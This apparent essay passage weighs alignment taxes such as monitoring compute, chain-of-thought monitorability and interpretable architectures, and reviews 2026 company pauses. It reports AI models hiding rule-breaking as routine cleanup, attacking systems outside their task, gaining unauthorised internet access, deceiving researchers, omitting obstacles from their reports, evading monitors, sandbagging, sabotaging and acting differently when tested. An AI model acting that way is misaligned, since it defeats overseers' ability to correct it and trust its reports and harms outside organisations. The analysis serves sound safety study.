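The most direct overhead is the computation needed to run the monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own training and evaluation work takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work itself, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation. Measured in Leike's unit, extra computation at the time of use, this is an alignment tax of about 20 per cent, provided the monitoring prevents harm that would otherwise occur. OpenAI's *Safety overview*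 (2026) reports that the company also monitors customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

Developers may also have to give up some training. Strong training pressure on the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions there, and *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, calls avoiding that pressure a "monitorability tax."

Longer reasoning also costs money. Monitors generally do better when a model writes more, so a developer can make a model somewhat easier to monitor by having it write more than it needs to. If a model can solve a problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning but must write 1,500 for a monitor to follow it reliably, the tax on its reasoning is 50 per cent.

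By contrast, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. On one set of coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. Astra can also do much harder tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

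Astra was better aligned than Sol by OpenAI's other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. As with robot programs, a more readable system can be less safe. Visible reasoning also doesn't prevent harm by itself. In simulated hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often considered whether a target was outside the scope of its task and then attacked it anyway, much as the robot agents in Xu and colleagues' tests mentioned the obstacle and then hit it.

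### A cheaper design that hides reasoning

If competition is making AI models harder to monitor, the cause may be a design that costs less to run. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* that part of Astra uses a looped transformer. An ordinary reasoning model generates each intermediate step as text, which then becomes part of its input. A looped transformer passes its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times without turning them into text, so a person can't read the intermediate steps.

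According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computation. Ordinary transformers, the readable design, would then need two to ten times as much computation, a tax of 100 to 900 per cent. Kahn doesn't name the studies, and the saving in a frontier model may differ. But a company would find a gap of that size hard to ignore when its customers are complaining about their bills.

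Astra isn't clear evidence that OpenAI traded readability for lower costs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and other OpenAI researchers said it had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. The system card also rules out, with some confidence, the architecture as the reason Astra can control its chain of thought better than earlier models. Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *Three kinds of competitiveness*, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Such a standard would contradict premise 5 of the competition argument, that no rule or agreement changes the payoffs.

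The loss may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep information about its eventual output in its chain of thought. This substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict the safety behaviour of unaltered models. If the method works on frontier models without much loss of capability, part of this tax will be temporary.

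### Language models built to be readable

Researchers have also tried to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and a person could trace them.

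One of the models had to close a quotation with the matching quotation mark. The part of the network responsible, which the researchers call a circuit, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text. Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models with similar overall performance.

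Reading one model's circuit also exposed a fault. The model set the number of brackets that close a list by averaging a "bracket detected" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The prediction was correct, and the same trick worked on dense models of similar ability, so reading a small model had revealed a weakness in models that people can't read.

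Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and they consider such models unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights one by one, which makes the extra computation more worthwhile but does not reduce it.

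A less demanding option is to use a readable model to study an unreadable one. Gao and colleagues trained readable, sparse models alongside a dense one, with connections that translate between their internal signals. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They suggest doing this for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. A developer could then accept the drawbacks of readability only where it matters most. So far, the method has worked only on very simple behaviour.

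### Alignment that costs little

Aligning a model can reduce its performance much less than making it interpretable does. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, which had no training on human feedback. In separate human evaluations, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the base version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On that evidence, the performance tax was strongly negative, meaning that alignment improved performance.

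The alignment in question mostly meant following instructions, which customers notice immediately and will pay for. Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. His example of a positive tax is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two rivals with fewer safeguards, became more widely used. Leike cautions that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways. A fair test would compare two versions of one generator that differed only in their safeguards.

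Leike thinks that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between companies' models. This is a judgement rather than a measurement. If a 10 per cent tax is prohibitive, OpenAI's 20 per cent for monitoring is already too much, unless the company has a cost advantage that offsets it or its rivals bear a similar tax.

More recently, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. In one version, about 1 per cent of the text consisted of invented articles and stories in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. The model trained on this version chose the misaligned option in 9 per cent of test questions, compared with 45 per cent for the model trained without these documents. On questions about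 situations the documents were not written to cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. The benefit also lasted through later training.

The average score on seven standard benchmarks fell from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47, depending on when in training the documents appeared. The alignment tax was therefore small but positive. Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of training preserved most of the safety benefit and lowered the average score by about 2 points, so a developer wouldn't have to retrain a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the loss could be due to chance. Each of their questions offered two written options, and a model that picks the right one may still behave differently when it has tools and a long task to finish.

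### What companies have given up

Tests can measure the size of an alignment tax but can't establish whether a company will accept it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally. The competition argument would lead us to expect this, because such a pledge commits a company to a delay that its rivals don't share. The decision shows that Anthropic was unwilling to promise in advance to accept an unlimited tax, but not that it would reject every limited one.

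OpenAI gave up training time for safety three times in the following summer and autumn. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. This pause ended on 1 October and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

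The third example of an alignment tax is a product that OpenAI withheld. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps, without permission*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had dropped a launch planned for October. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

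OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the delay cost it some sales but not its place in the market. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI may have held back GPT-6.1 partly for commercial reasons. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI would pay for safety that customers can't see.

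Monitorability is closer to that kind of safety, and here OpenAI has been less strict. In September it promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the November system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults OpenAI cited for withholding GPT-6.1.

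Anthropic then gave up more for safety than its abandoned pledge would have suggested. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out voluntary steps the company was taking in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei described the delays as costly and the six-week training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Technical staff will use the time to work on safety, security and alignment.

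Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The company had been public for only 11 days, and a share price can move for many reasons, but the rise still counts against the idea that every delay lowers a company's share price. Investors might think, for example, that a pause makes a ruinous accident or a harsh new law less likely.

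Both companies' delays have so far lasted weeks. In Gan's race model, a common rule would add 51 months to the most dangerous period of development. Amodei doesn't propose anything on that scale. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. These companies can evidently withstand short delays, but nobody has tested whether one could withstand a long delay that its rivals refused to adopt.

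### How frontier models differ from robots

When a robot arm injures someone, the victim is usually an employee of the factory that bought it, so the buyer has reasons to care about safety. Harm from a frontier model more often falls on outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KTVU also lists break-ins at other companies by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, mostly during the developers' own tests. A customer choosing between two models has little reason to pay extra to protect such organisations, so buyers' demand for safety is likely to be weaker than the robot case suggests. Developers do bear some of the consequences, however, since incidents like these led OpenAI to pause training.

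Buyers also find it harder to judge the safety of an AI model than that of a robot. A factory can inspect a robot's program, measure the distance between the arm and the nearest worker, and watch the machine for a month. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares AI vendors' controls, notes that OpenAI's customers get summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the original text, and that some of Anthropic's most capable models leave the reasoning out by default. Even a customer who would pay for monitorability can't easily check which model offers more.

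Outside evaluators can make up for some of this. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. As with the reasons lenders give for refusing credit, disclosure is worth little unless someone has enough access to check it, and here too the robot case is too optimistic a guide to frontier models.

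A lead may also compound faster in AI. A factory with a better robot arm produces more goods, but the arm doesn't design its successor. AI models increasingly help to build the next generation, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Suppose that a safer design loses a fraction τ of its capability in each generation and that the whole loss carries over to the next. After n generations, the ratio of the rival's capability to the safer developer's is

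1 / (1 − τ)^n

With a tax of 3 per cent, the rival is 36 per cent ahead after ten generations. With a tax of 10 per cent, it is almost three times as capable. With the same 10 per cent tax, a robot maker's rival would be only about 11 per cent ahead, because the loss doesn't accumulate. The calculation exaggerates the effect if only part of each loss carries over, but it shows why a tax that a robot maker could survive might ruin an AI developer, which makes the robot case too optimistic a guide on this point. Anthropic's new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones is a deliberate tax of this kind.

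The robot case overstates how long a less capable AI product could keep its customers, because AI models are easier to copy than robots. A robot maker that wins new customers has to build, ship and install more arms, which gives slower rivals time to respond. An AI company can serve new customers by running the same weights on more chips, and those customers can switch with little effort. Some niches in robotics lasted because plants replace their equipment slowly, which has no obvious equivalent in AI.

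But rivals can also copy each other through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the safer developer in the example above could halve the rival's percentage lead in every generation this way, the lead under a 10 per cent tax would settle at 12.5 per cent in the long run instead of continuing to grow. The robot case would then overstate how long a lead lasts. A company also needs to train better behaviour into a model only once to get it in every copy.

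However, visible reasoning makes a model easier to distil, which gives companies a commercial reason to hide it. Kahn notes that a model is harder to distil when part of its reasoning never becomes text, and American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying reasoning through distillation. A company can still show a model's chain of thought to its own monitors, so hiding it from customers need not make the model less safe. But hiding it does stop customers from rewarding the company whose models are easier to monitor.

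The largest difference may be that frontier models have no readable substitute. For many robot jobs, a buyer can choose a program that does nearly as well as a neural policy, or an agent that does better. The weight-sparse results suggest that building a readable frontier model with current methods would take at least 100 times the computation, which makes the robot figures look far too hopeful by comparison. The gap is smaller if the aim is to prevent particular harms rather than to understand the whole model. A frontier model can write a short program for a routine job, and a person can check the program before anyone runs it. For work that can't be reduced to a program, developers have to rely on monitoring, which requires far fewer resources than full readability but also establishes much less.

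Finally, a frontier model may be able to conceal what it is doing. A finished robot program behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, so a long run of successful tests is good evidence about later use under the same conditions. A frontier model, by contrast, may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

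Suppose a model identifies 41 per cent of tests as possible tests and always behaves well in those. Only 59 tests in every 100 are then informative, so an evaluator needs about 70 per cent more tests to reach the same confidence. If the model identifies every test, no number of tests is enough. It may also identify some tests without writing that down.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that it can do with little written reasoning. The tests also don't establish how Astra tends to behave without such instructions. Even so, they suggest that the robot case is too hopeful a guide to frontier models, because robot developers can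 usually trust their measurements of a safety benefit. OpenAI is investigating monitors that use a model's internal activity instead of its text, which might work even when the chain of thought is empty.
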